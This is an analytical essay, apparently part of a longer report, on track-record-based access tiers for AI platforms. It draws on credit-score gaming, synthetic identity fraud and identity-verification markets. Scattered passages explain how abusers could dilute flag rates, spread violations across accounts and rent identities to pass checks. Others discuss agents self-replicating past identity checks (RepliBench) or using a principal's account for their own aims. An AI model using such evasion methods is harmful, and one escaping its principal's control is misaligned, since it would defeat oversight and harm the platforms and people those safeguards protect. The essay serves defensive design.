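No AI agent is publicly known to have reached a restricted cybersecurity or biology tier on a record it built itself, probably mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't grant those tiers for good behaviour on their platforms. A company like XBOW could cite its credits for finding vulnerabilities in an application, but a reviewer would be judging the company as well as its agent. The closest documented parallel is HackerOne's private programmes, where a good enough record can lead to an invitation without an application.

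The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Both undisclosed operations described here became public because someone involved revealed them. The Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators after their experiment ended, and Kai Gritun told a security company's engineer that it was an AI. An operator who wanted to keep a high tier would have no reason to reveal the operation.

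## Scores and error rates as targets: lessons from consumer credit

HackerOne's Signal summarizes months of reports in one number, and an API's error rate does the same for thousands of requests. A client that knows which number determines its access tier can try to improve that number without improving its behavior. Consumer lenders have dealt with this problem for decades, because credit scores are calculated from borrowers' track records by a formula, and a high score can save a borrower money.

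Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Borrowers who pay off their debts raise their credit scores and become safer customers. They can also raise their scores by paying to be added to a stranger's old credit card account, but this leaves them as likely to default as before. Similarly, a client on an AI platform can lower its percentage of forbidden requests by fixing the faulty program that sends them, or it can game the percentage by adding thousands of harmless requests while still sending the forbidden ones.

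### How people respond to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as two moves. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then changes whatever the rule measures if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing it. The institution wants to sort people by what they were like before they changed anything.

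Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families that already own at least 100 books, each book costs $10, and a place is worth $500 to any family. Each family will then buy up to 49 books to get a place. If the school requires 100 books, families that started with as few as 51 will get in. If it requires 149, it will admit exactly the families it wants, but a family that started with 100 books must spend $490 on books it doesn't need.

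Like Spence's signal, this rule fails once the people it is meant to exclude can meet it cheaply. If some families can get books for $1 each, they can reach the threshold of 149 books even if they start with none, and any threshold high enough to stop them also excludes most of the families the school wants.

Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted. A better defence is to measure things that a dishonest person can't change without giving up the benefit they want. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malware defeats the purpose of sending it. On data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a rule that took the difficulty of such changes into account identified spam more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers did little gaming.

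### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorised user has a cardholder's permission to use an account but doesn't owe the debt. American lenders generally report the account's full history under both people's names to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep files on borrowers. Regulators have required this for spouses since 1975, because lenders had been reporting joint accounts only under the husband's name and married women were being refused credit as a result. The bureaus' files don't usually show which authorised users are spouses, so the companies that design credit scores traditionally counted the account's history for every authorised user.

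Starting in 2007, companies sold places on other people's credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer paid a fee, the cardholder received part of it, and the customer's credit file soon showed years of on-time payments on a card he had never held.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much this could help. The three Federal Reserve economists added a 16-year-old card account with a $15,000 limit and no late payments to each of 232,467 real credit records. They scored every record before and after with their own model, which ranks borrowers by percentile from 0 to 100.

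The average score rose by only 6.9 points. But for people with at most two accounts of their own, it rose from 44.6 to 64.0. About half of the subprime borrowers in this group (those lenders consider high risks) moved into a better category. Of subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments, only 7.9% reached the next category. These gains are close to the most a buyer could expect, because the added account was older and larger than about 90% of real ones.

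Simulations by FICO, the best-known maker of American credit scores, fit this pattern. Duque-Ribeiro reports in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that adding clean accounts rarely lifted low-scoring people into the 700s quickly. The Federal Trade Commission used that finding in court against a firm that had promised such gains. A rented history greatly helps someone with almost no record, such as a newly invented identity, but does little for someone with a bad record.

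FICO initially planned to ignore authorised-user accounts. Consumer Action's *FICO stops authorized users' credit scores* warned that this would significantly lower the scores of newcomers such as students and recent immigrants, who use these accounts to build a history quickly. FICO settled on a compromise. myFICO's *How do authorized user accounts impact the FICO Score?* explains that recent versions of the score give these accounts less weight than a person's own, while older versions still treat the two alike. Lenders that still use an older version are as exposed as they were in 2007.

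Avery and colleagues also rebuilt their model without these accounts. Its ability to separate good borrowers from bad ones barely changed, falling from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard 100-point measure. The average authorised user's score fell by 0.3 points, but the scores of authorised users with at most two accounts of their own fell by an average of 5.2. The model's predictions also worsened more for people with short or sparse histories than for most others. The accounts had contained real information about these people, often because a parent or spouse was helping them financially. Closing the loophole would therefore do lenders little harm, but it would hurt the borrowers with the least other evidence in their favour.

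AI platforms have a similar loophole wherever standing belongs to an organisation. A new agent added to an established company's account starts with the company's limits and history without having earned them.

### Invented borrowers and the bust-out

A synthetic identity combines real and made-up details, such as a child's Social Security number and a false name, into a person who doesn't exist. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains how credit bureaus accidentally help create them. A bureau opens a file when a lender first asks about somebody, even if the lender rejects the application, and the file then makes the person look real. Industry analysts estimate that nearly half of these identities use piggybacking to build credit faster.

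People who run synthetic identities behave like model customers for months or years until the bust-out, when they borrow all they can and disappear. In 2013, American prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had used more than 7,000 synthetic identities and 25,000 credit cards during a decade. The ring raised its credit limits gradually by making small purchases and regular payments. It stole at least $200 million, or about $28,600 per identity, and some experts put the total near $1 billion.

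Lenders find such schemes hard to detect when they review one borrower at a time. The same ring used 1,800 mailing addresses, an average of about four identities per address, but no single borrower's file would have shown the sharing. By one estimate cited by the Federal Reserve, ordinary fraud models fail to flag 85% to 95% of applicants later identified as synthetic.

Lenders also lost a way to check applicants when the government changed how it assigned Social Security numbers for an unrelated purpose. Until 2011, a number's first digits indicated where it was issued, and a lender could compare this with the applicant's story. The government then began assigning numbers at random, partly to protect them, and the check stopped working for new ones. Douceur had warned in 2002 that identity systems could lose safeguards by accident in this way.

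Estimates of the losses differ so widely that they give only a rough sense of scale. For 2020, the Federal Reserve put losses to American financial institutions at $20 billion, while research reported by CFO Dive put losses on unsecured credit, such as cards and personal loans, at $1.8 billion and projected more than $3.1 billion for 2026. Some of the difference comes from which loans the estimates cover, but much of it arises because lenders often can't tell a bust-out from an ordinary default. Investigating a failed account costs money, so many lenders write off the loss as bad debt.

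The credit bureau TransUnion measures exposure, the amount that lenders stand to lose on open accounts. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* puts American lenders' exposure to this fraud at $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026. It attributes the fraud's growth partly to AI, which has removed much of the manual work of maintaining an identity. That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. TransUnion's *What is synthetic identity fraud* put exposure at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, so if the definitions are comparable, exposure has fallen by 27%. TransUnion also sells tools against this fraud, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger.

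### Adding a second score

Credit bureaus have responded by adding a score for the chance that a borrower is synthetic, meaning invented, alongside the usual score for the chance of default. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) applies such a score to car loans held by super-prime borrowers, whose ordinary credit scores are in the top category. Of those with a low risk of being synthetic, 0.3% were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 7.9% of those with a high risk.

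A 26-fold difference is impressive for a group the ordinary score had treated as uniformly safe. But a lender that refused all the high-risk borrowers would turn away nearly twelve who were not seriously late for every one who was. Some of those twelve may be waiting to bust out, and others are presumably real people with unusual files. For an access tier, a score like this is better for choosing which applications to review more closely than for rejecting them automatically.

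Fraudsters have also learned to exploit protections for honest borrowers. In credit washing, a borrower falsely claims identity theft so that a credit bureau removes an unpaid debt from their file. TransUnion reports that removals based on identity theft claims, which it considers closely linked to credit washing, rose 595% between January 2024 and June 2026. Of the accounts opened after such a removal, lenders wrote off 12.5% early on, compared with 3.7% of similar accounts. In October 2026, TransUnion introduced risk scores for synthetic identity fraud and credit washing (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*). It designed them to help lenders explain refusals as American credit law requires.

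Real victims of identity theft need the dispute process but may now face more suspicion when they use it. Bureaus generally presume that the first person to use a Social Security number is its owner, so a victim whose number a fraudster used first must prove who she is. A child may discover the problem only at 18, when she applies for a first loan. AI platforms will face a similar choice about how much of a flag a successful appeal should erase. Erasing it completely gives clients an incentive to contest everything, but if an appeal erases nothing, a client whom the filter flagged by mistake can never recover.

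### The Kenya experiment

Score makers usually respond to gaming after it happens. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried to anticipate it in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps, which judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install a similar app for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations prevented them from lending, so their app paid people for appearing to have certain characteristics.

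In some weeks the app offered no incentive, so the researchers could observe ordinary behaviour. In others it paid people to change one behaviour, for example by giving them 3 shillings for every text they sent, which showed how easily they could change it. People found outgoing texts much easier to change than outgoing calls, and their own actions easier to change than behaviours that depended on others, such as incoming calls. The researchers then built a rule that gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change.

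Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. They randomly assigned each participant to the new rule or an ordinary one, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret. The ordinary rule for income relied heavily on sending few texts, which was easy to imitate. The new rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and left most of the weight on calls. The table shows the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error), averaged over the predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity.

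| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When people could see how the rule worked, the robust version's error was 13% smaller than the ordinary version's. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised error by 23%, while switching from the secret ordinary rule to the disclosed robust one raised error by 8%. When nobody was gaming the rules, the robust one was almost as accurate as the ordinary one.

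"Manipulation-proof" is too strong a description, since the robust rule's error also grew after disclosure. The comparison under disclosure rests on only 468 weekly results, and neither rule was good to begin with, because the average payment was only about $3. Phone use explained about 2% of the differences in income, and a robust rule can only protect the information a measure already contains.

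The method also needs realistic estimates of how hard gaming is. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. The gap between a person and an AI agent is probably much larger for repetitive tasks. A platform could adapt the experiment by paying testers to raise accounts' scores with agents, measuring how hard each signal is to manipulate, and giving less weight to the easiest ones.

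An alternative is to retrain an ordinary rule whenever people learn to game it, which Björkegren and colleagues also simulated. Gaming raised the ordinary rule's squared error from 0.3 to 3,961. Retraining reduced it to 626 after one round, 8 after two and 4 after three, compared with 2 for the robust rule. Retraining worked in this simulation, but only after two rounds of very bad decisions. A lender may survive such rounds if its loans are small, but a platform that unlocks exploit writing might not want to risk even one.

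### Error rates and severity-weighted counts

An error rate is particularly easy to game because the client controls the denominator. A client with 20 violations in 1,000 requests has a rate of 2%. If it sends another 9,000 harmless requests, the rate falls to 0.2%, though the 20 violations did just as much harm. At a tenth of a cent per request, the extra requests cost $9.

The platform could instead count violations and give serious ones more weight. Harmless requests then can't reduce the total, but the count penalises clients for being large. The example below gives a minor flag 1 point and a severe one 100. It assumes the filter wrongly flags one honest request in 10,000 and the abuser's extra requests are too bland to raise any flags.

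| Client | Requests | Flags | Error rate | Weighted count | Flags above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuser | 1,000 | 20, one severe | 2% | 119 | 19.9 |
| Same abuser with added requests | 10,000 | 20, one severe | 0.2% | 119 | 19 |
| Honest newcomer | 50 | 1, mistaken | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Large honest company | 2,000,000 | 200, all mistaken | 0.01% | 200 | 0 |

A maximum flag rate of 1% would block a newcomer with one mistaken flag in 50 requests, which is a rate of 2%, but admit an abuser who had lowered their rate by adding harmless requests. About 0.5% of honest newcomers, or 500 in every 100,000, would have at least one mistaken flag in their first 50 requests. The platform could wait for more requests before calculating a rate, but every new account would then have no rate during the wait.

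A maximum weighted count of 100 would catch the abuser in both cases and let the newcomer through, but it would also stop the large company, which exceeds the limit only because it sends two million requests. Severity weights create another kind of false positive. A toxicologist who asks about lethal doses could reach the limit with one mistaken flag, just as an honest penetration tester would usually fail a clean-record rule.

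The last column avoids some of these problems by subtracting the number of mistaken flags expected from an honest client of the same size:

Excess flags = flags − (requests × false-flag rate)

Now 9,000 harmless requests improve the abuser's figure by less than one flag, instead of dividing it by ten. A limit of 10 would stop the abuser and spare both honest clients in the table. However, the number of mistaken flags varies by chance. An honest company expecting 200 would exceed that number by more than 10 about a quarter of the time, so the platform would have to allow large clients a margin of perhaps 40. An abuser of that size could hide dozens of violations within the margin. For large clients, the platform has to examine the severe flags individually, because the total is too imprecise to show whether any of them are real.

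All of these measures treat each account separately, so an operator who spreads 20 violations over 20 accounts has one flag on each, the same as the unlucky newcomer.

### Wikipedia's 500 edits and 30 days

Since 2016, English Wikipedia has automatically given accounts "extended confirmed" status after 500 edits and 30 days. Only accounts with this status can edit articles on certain contentious subjects, including the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Correcting a comma counts as much toward the 500 edits as writing a new article.

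Some editors have responded by making hundreds of trivial changes and then moving straight to the restricted articles. Banned editors have also returned under new accounts and reached the threshold again. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, trivial edits made for this purpose count as gaming, and administrators can remove the status. Editors can't shorten the 30-day wait, but it takes no effort. At 30 seconds each, 500 small edits take a person about four hours, which was a modest obstacle even before AI agents.

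The threshold still has some value because it stops people who open an account in anger and want to rewrite an article the same afternoon. But it also excludes knowledgeable newcomers from the restricted subjects, however good their first 499 edits are.

Wikipedia can tolerate a weak threshold because every edit is public. If most of an account's 500 edits only moved a comma, other editors can see that and undo whatever the account does next. An AI platform that promoted clients at a similar threshold would often be unable to undo the consequences. Its clients' requests are also private, so outsiders couldn't help find the ones made only to reach the threshold.

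### Where the comparison with credit fails

Lenders share borrowers' records, so someone who defaults on one card will have trouble getting another elsewhere. AI companies exchange some information about threats but have no equivalent of a credit bureau, so a client banned by one can generally apply to another with a clean record. Sharing is imperfect in credit too. The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* describes borrowers with good scores who take out loans from several lenders on the same day, before any lender can see the others' loans. An agent could do the same on many AI platforms at once, and no later update to a shared file would expose it.

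A default is also easy to see. In building their model, Avery and colleagues counted a borrower as bad if any account fell 90 days behind within 18 months. Lenders can therefore check which scores predicted trouble and correct the formula. An AI provider sees a request for exploit code and the model's answer, but not the break-in that may follow on someone else's network. A filter's flag is only a guess about misuse, so a platform that tunes its score to predict flags may learn to predict the filter's mistakes. Lenders also lose some feedback when they record a bust-out as ordinary bad debt, but they still know that the debt wasn't paid.

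A lender risks its own money, and the credit limit caps most of the loss. In 2016, the average synthetic identity cost a lender about $15,000, according to an estimate cited by the Federal Reserve. Lenders can accept some losses of that size and cover them with interest from honest borrowers. Volume tiers are similar, since a platform that raises a client's limit before payment risks roughly the amount of an unpaid bill. When a client misuses a capability tier, other people bear most of the harm, no limit on the account caps it, and the provider can't make up for it by charging honest clients slightly more.

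## Identity checks as a limit on the number of records

An operator who spreads 20 violations over 20 accounts gets past any score calculated separately for each account. If the platform uses identity checks to limit each person to one account, the operator needs 20 people to do this.

Identity also changes what happens after misuse. A platform that remembers a banned person's document or face can refuse it next time, so the ban lasts. It can also give the person's name to the police or a court. The condition for profitable misuse then gains a term:

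G > p × min(R, V) + q × L

As before, G is the gain, p the chance of a ban, R the replacement cost and V the account's future value. The new term accounts for legal risk, where q is the chance that the authorities reach the operator over this act and L is what the operator would then lose.

Suppose the platform catches half of all misuse, and the account is worth a great deal to the operator. If a replacement needs only a 26-cent phone code, misuse is profitable when it earns more than 13 cents. If the operator must pay a stranger $50 to take an identity check, about the lowest asking price in November 2026, that threshold rises to $25. Operators who use their own names also risk legal action, and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 adds $1,000 to the threshold. In this example, the legal risk deters misuse far more than the price of a new account does, but an operator who rents someone else's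 identity escapes most of that risk.

Identity checks are more effective against large fleets. An operator who loses one account a day would spend $95 a year on phone codes, but $18,250 on rented identities. That operator would also have to find 365 people a year to rent from, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

### Four kinds of proof

An identity check can establish that a client is human, a unique person, a named person or a registered organisation. Whether the check limits the number of records depends on which of these it establishes.

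Proof of being human, such as a puzzle or a live selfie that isn't matched against any record, keeps out unattended programs, but one person can pass it for a thousand accounts. Proof of being a unique person shows that the person isn't already enrolled, so the checker has to compare each newcomer with everyone on the service, though it need not learn anyone's name. Proof of being a named person ties the account to a legal identity. It limits the number of accounts only if the platform also refuses to accept the same person twice, a separate rule that is easy to leave out. Proof of being a registered organisation ties the account to an entry in a company register, and in many countries one person can register several companies.

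| Proof | Limit on records | Does a ban last? | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | No | Nobody |
| Unique person | One per person | Yes, on that service | Nobody by name |
| Named person | One per person, if the platform refuses duplicates | Yes, on the same condition | The named person |
| Registered organisation | As many as the operator can register or buy | Until the operator uses another company | The company and its directors |

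A malicious person with one target can truthfully prove that they are human, that they are a unique person, and what their real name is, and can set up a company to pass a company registration check. The only deterrent is that they have given their real name. An operator who wants many accounts can pass the human test for every account, but can pass the unique-person test only once and needs other people to pass it for the rest. Requiring company registration stops such an operator only if the platform checks who owns each company.

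An intruder in an honest client's account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the client already has. Neither does an agent that uses its principal's account to pursue its own aim. To open a separate account, that agent would have to forge one of the four proofs or pay a person to supply it, because it has none of them itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that use its API in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that the check required a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. This slows an operator down but doesn't cap the total number of organisations. One willing person could verify five within a year, and 20 people could verify 100. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew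 that the check was a "baby step" and that it verified organisations but not their individual users.

OpenAI checks individuals more closely before giving them access to riskier abilities. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for security researchers requires a government ID and other know-your-customer checks, and also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The identity-verification company Persona carries out the process. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device or return to ordinary access. The passkey makes an account harder to steal but doesn't limit how many accounts a person can hold.

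Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported. It also uses Persona for these checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, identity cards stored on a phone and temporary paper documents. Someone verifying an organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own photo ID.

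The organisation check is meant to do more than confirm that a company exists. Under *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic has since September 2025 barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer its products, wherever the subsidiary operates. A registration number isn't enough to establish who owns a company, because ownership may run through several companies in several countries.

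Neither company checks everyone. Anthropic asks for identification when a user wants certain capabilities, as part of routine checks on the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. When it added verification data to its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson quoted by dev.ua said the change affected a "small group of users". The update applied to personal accounts but not business or developer accounts, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*.

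Selective checks spare most honest people the trouble, but they also leave most of an operator's accounts unchecked. If a platform checked 5% of a thousand accounts, the operator would need 50 rented identities instead of a thousand, and the average cost per account would fall from $50 to $2.50. The trigger for a check can also miss an obvious case. In a May 2026 essay, the policy researcher Zilan Qian wrote that she felt lucky she could still use Claude from mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it, without being asked for identification.

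### The market in other people's identities

By November 2026, sellers were offering to get people through Anthropic's identity check. The evidence comes mostly from advertisements and social media, and it is stronger for the existence of a market than for any particular story about it.

The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts that sellers had verified with the identities of Indonesians. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340 at seven yuan to the dollar), depending on the subscription, according to *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. Much of the highest price probably pays for the subscription itself.

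The Telegram channel Baza described a similar trade in Russia. Intermediaries charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, or $50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026). They recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in factories, and paid them a small share. Life.ru receives funding from the Russian government. The government has no obvious stake in this story, but the funding makes Life.ru a weak sole source.

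These reports give sellers' asking prices but don't show how often the accounts worked. The sellers HK01 found wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic would take no action against an account, and Life.ru warned that buyers might lose access even after a successful check. A seller who expected accounts to last could attract customers by guaranteeing them, so the refusal suggests that many accounts don't last. If only a quarter lasted long enough to be useful, a working account would cost about $200 instead of $50.

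The best-known story, which is also the least certain, describes a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra to pay villagers to take the check in person. It appeared in a post on a Chinese social network, and the Indonesian outlet Tirto then reported it. Similar posts circulated on X. *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), on the Indonesian blog Bhyllabus l'énigme, noted on November 9 that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed any of it. Antipov wrote on November 26 that there was still no independent confirmation of a completed sale.

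The practice was plausible before those posts appeared. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian wrote in May that recruiters were travelling to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people for in-person verification. She based this on informal conversations and desk research. She also cited an older case involving Worldcoin, which gives people a digital identity after scanning their irises. Middlemen sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

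Better forgery detection won't stop a recruited person from passing the check, because the document is genuine, the face matches, and a living person is holding the phone. The platform has to look for other signs, such as many accounts behaving alike after verification. In September 2026 Persona introduced a service that re-examines suspicious checks after they finish, but Antipov notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses it or how well it finds stand-ins.

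People whose identities are sold take on most of the legal risk. If someone commits a crime through the account, investigators will first find the building worker or villager whose passport is on file. Qian adds that a seller can reuse the same face to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. A check meant to ensure accountability can therefore get the wrong person blamed, and someone who received a small one-time payment is unlikely to have understood that risk.

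### Can an agent pass on its own?

An agent that could pass identity checks by forgery would need no recruits, so the checks would no longer limit the number of records. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested part of this ability with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that measure whether an AI system could copy itself and keep the copies running. Such a system would have to rent computers, and some providers ask customers for identification. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each. But the models struggled with the identity checks, which were among the main obstacles to completing the whole process.

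In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported a 60% success rate on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world. The success rate combines many skills, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from passing identity checks. Both results also concern models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are useful as history but don't establish a limit on what current agents can do.

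The ten attempts matter because a real agent would also get more than one. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance in a hundred. Anthropic has to allow people several attempts because blurry photographs are common. A platform that wants to keep agents out should therefore limit attempts across linked accounts as well as within each account, or a check that rejects 99% of forgeries will still let some through.

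Evidence from the market is more recent but indirect. Qian wrote that AI tools could already make fake documents and faces good enough to pass checks on major platforms. In November, however, users of Chinese-language forums were criticising the quality of synthetic documents for Claude and warning each other that the sites selling them might be collecting buyers' photographs. Sellers with access to these tools were still looking for real people, which suggests that forgeries did not reliably pass Anthropic's check, though real people may simply have been cheap to recruit.

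Persona's own figures also support this. In the first half of 2026, it rejected more than 27 million selfies that showed signs of fraud, across companies in many industries. In 86.2% of cases, someone had shown the camera a false image or another imitation, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. But Persona can count only the attempts it caught. If AI-made faces are harder to catch than printed photographs, they will make up a larger share of the successful attempts than of the ones Persona counted, and Persona has little reason to emphasize this because it sells the checks.

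An agent doesn't need to pass an identity check unaided. If it has access to money, it could pay an intermediary, as its operator could, and the relevant limit is then the $50 price rather than the agent's benchmark score. The check still forces the agent to involve a person, who leaves traces and may refuse.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

Handing a passport to an AI company is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to use a chatbot. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to limit each person to one account without learning who they are. Their proposal develops the same idea as Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

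A government or private issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, then gives them a credential, in effect a secret key stored on their phone. When the person joins a service, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and creates a pseudonym for that service alone. If the person tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the service can refuse. Another service would see a different pseudonym, and the two services couldn't match the pseudonyms even if they pooled their records with the issuer's.

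The scheme relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could not appear in person or break well-designed cryptography. The first limit should last longer than the second, so it matters that applicants enrol in person. An issuer that accepts them over a video call loses that advantage.

Like a passport check, a personhood credential limits the number of records and makes a ban last, at least on one service, but it gives the platform no name to pass to the police. This seems a good tradeoff for a volume tier, because a distiller who needs thousands of accounts would need thousands of people, while a student could stay anonymous. For a tier that unlocks exploit writing, the platform will want to know who is responsible.

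The credential also doesn't solve the problem of rented identities. A villager who will take a passport check for cash will presumably also enrol for a credential and hand over the phone, and the Worldcoin sales suggest a price. Adler and colleagues discussed asking holders to confirm from time to time that they still control the credential, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. That would raise the cost of renting, because the buyer would have to keep in touch with the seller. If the seller charged $10 per confirmation and the service required one every month, a $50 identity would cost $170 over its first year. Honest users would also have to confirm twelve times a year, with no benefit to themselves.

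The number of issuers involves another compromise. A single issuer can shut a person out of much of the internet by refusing to enrol them, and Adler and colleagues list this concentration of power among the main dangers. With five issuers, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, but everyone else can collect five credentials, so an operator would need 200 people for a thousand accounts. This is still far better than no limit, and a platform could probably tolerate it.

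### Tying each agent to a principal

All these checks examine a person, but agents do the work on a growing number of accounts. Binding an agent to a principal means giving it a credential that names, or at least points to, the person or organisation it acts for. A platform could then assess the combined conduct of all of a principal's agents across accounts, and ban the principal instead of the agent, which is easy to restart.

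*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work by extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user authorises a particular agent and sets limits on what it may do. The agent presents this authorisation to each service, which can check it and record who delegated the task. An agent authorised to read bug reports could not use the same authorisation to test a bank's network. Adler and colleagues suggested a private variant, in which an agent shows that it is acting for a real person without revealing who.

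Binding a record to the principal helps when an owner swaps one agent for another under the same name, because the record still applies to the principal. It also discourages owners from spreading violations across many agents, since the violations would all count against one total.

Whether anyone can require identity checks depends on where the agent works. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can keep a list of them, but nobody can insist on credentials in an open environment. Reid and colleagues count standards for agent identity among the things that are still missing and that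 other controls depend on. OpenAI and Anthropic can make identity checks a condition of access to their own services, but they can't do much about an agent's accounts elsewhere.

The credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. For example, an agent can be bound to a recruited building worker who is its principal on paper but doesn't know it exists.

### People whom the checks shut out

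Identity checks always exclude some honest people, including those without a passport or national identity card. Anthropic also refuses temporary paper documents and identity cards stored on phones, which affects people who are waiting for a replacement or whose country has moved its cards onto phones. It has good security reasons for both refusals. For example, a screenshot of a digital card is easy to copy. It accepts several kinds of document and lets people who run out of attempts ask for help.

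Nationality has caused a sharper dispute. In October 2026, users reported that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes New Zealand but not Russia. People in Georgia and Armenia described the same experience. One published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team. It stated that automated systems had found many signals of violations and that staff had confirmed them, but it didn't name a violation.

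Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report on October 29. It has said in general that it uses verification to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, and that users can appeal bans. It has also said that it may ban an account after verification for various reasons, but it has not said that a Russian passport is one of them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the suspensions, and said nobody had established whether the letter was genuine.

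Anthropic's published rules, as summarised in Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees even when they live abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such regions. The rules don't exclude people by citizenship. A Russian programmer in Georgia who works remotely for a Moscow company is excluded, but one who works for a Georgian company is not. In November some outlets reported the rule about employees as new. Meduza found that the list of supported countries was the same in May and November.

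Several explanations fit what users have described. Anthropic or Persona may treat a Russian passport as disqualifying, or as one signal among several. Some of those affected may have worked for Russian companies or used Claude from inside Russia, as other users reportedly had before Anthropic blocked them in early October. The reports are also a skewed sample. Anthropic asks only some users for identification, perhaps because their accounts already look suspicious, and a Russian who passes has no reason to post about it. Some people with Chinese passports passed even though China isn't supported either, which is evidence against a rule that rejects every passport from an unsupported country. But the immediate timing suggests that something in the document mattered.

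Governments can also force companies to ask about nationality. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to assess users' nationality. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone. Of the four kinds of proof, only a check on a named person can show a user's nationality, and a personhood credential would hide it by design.

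These exclusions also weaken the security that the checks are meant to provide. Life.ru traces the Russian trade in verified accounts to the wave of checks that began in October. The trade's customers are probably mostly ordinary people who want a chatbot. Their money pays for recruiters, contacts on building sites and practice at passing checks, all of which a distiller or an attacker can then use. Every honest person turned away by a check is a potential customer for that trade. A platform that gave such people another route, for example by accepting a residence permit along with a foreign passport, would lose little protection and leave the sellers with fewer customers.

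## Resold, stolen and hijacked accounts

A track record belongs to an account, so whoever controls the account benefits from it. An operator who doesn't want to spend months earning a good record can buy or steal an account that has one, or take over an agent that already works for a trusted company. In each case, the platform may have judged the original client correctly.

### When a good name changes hands

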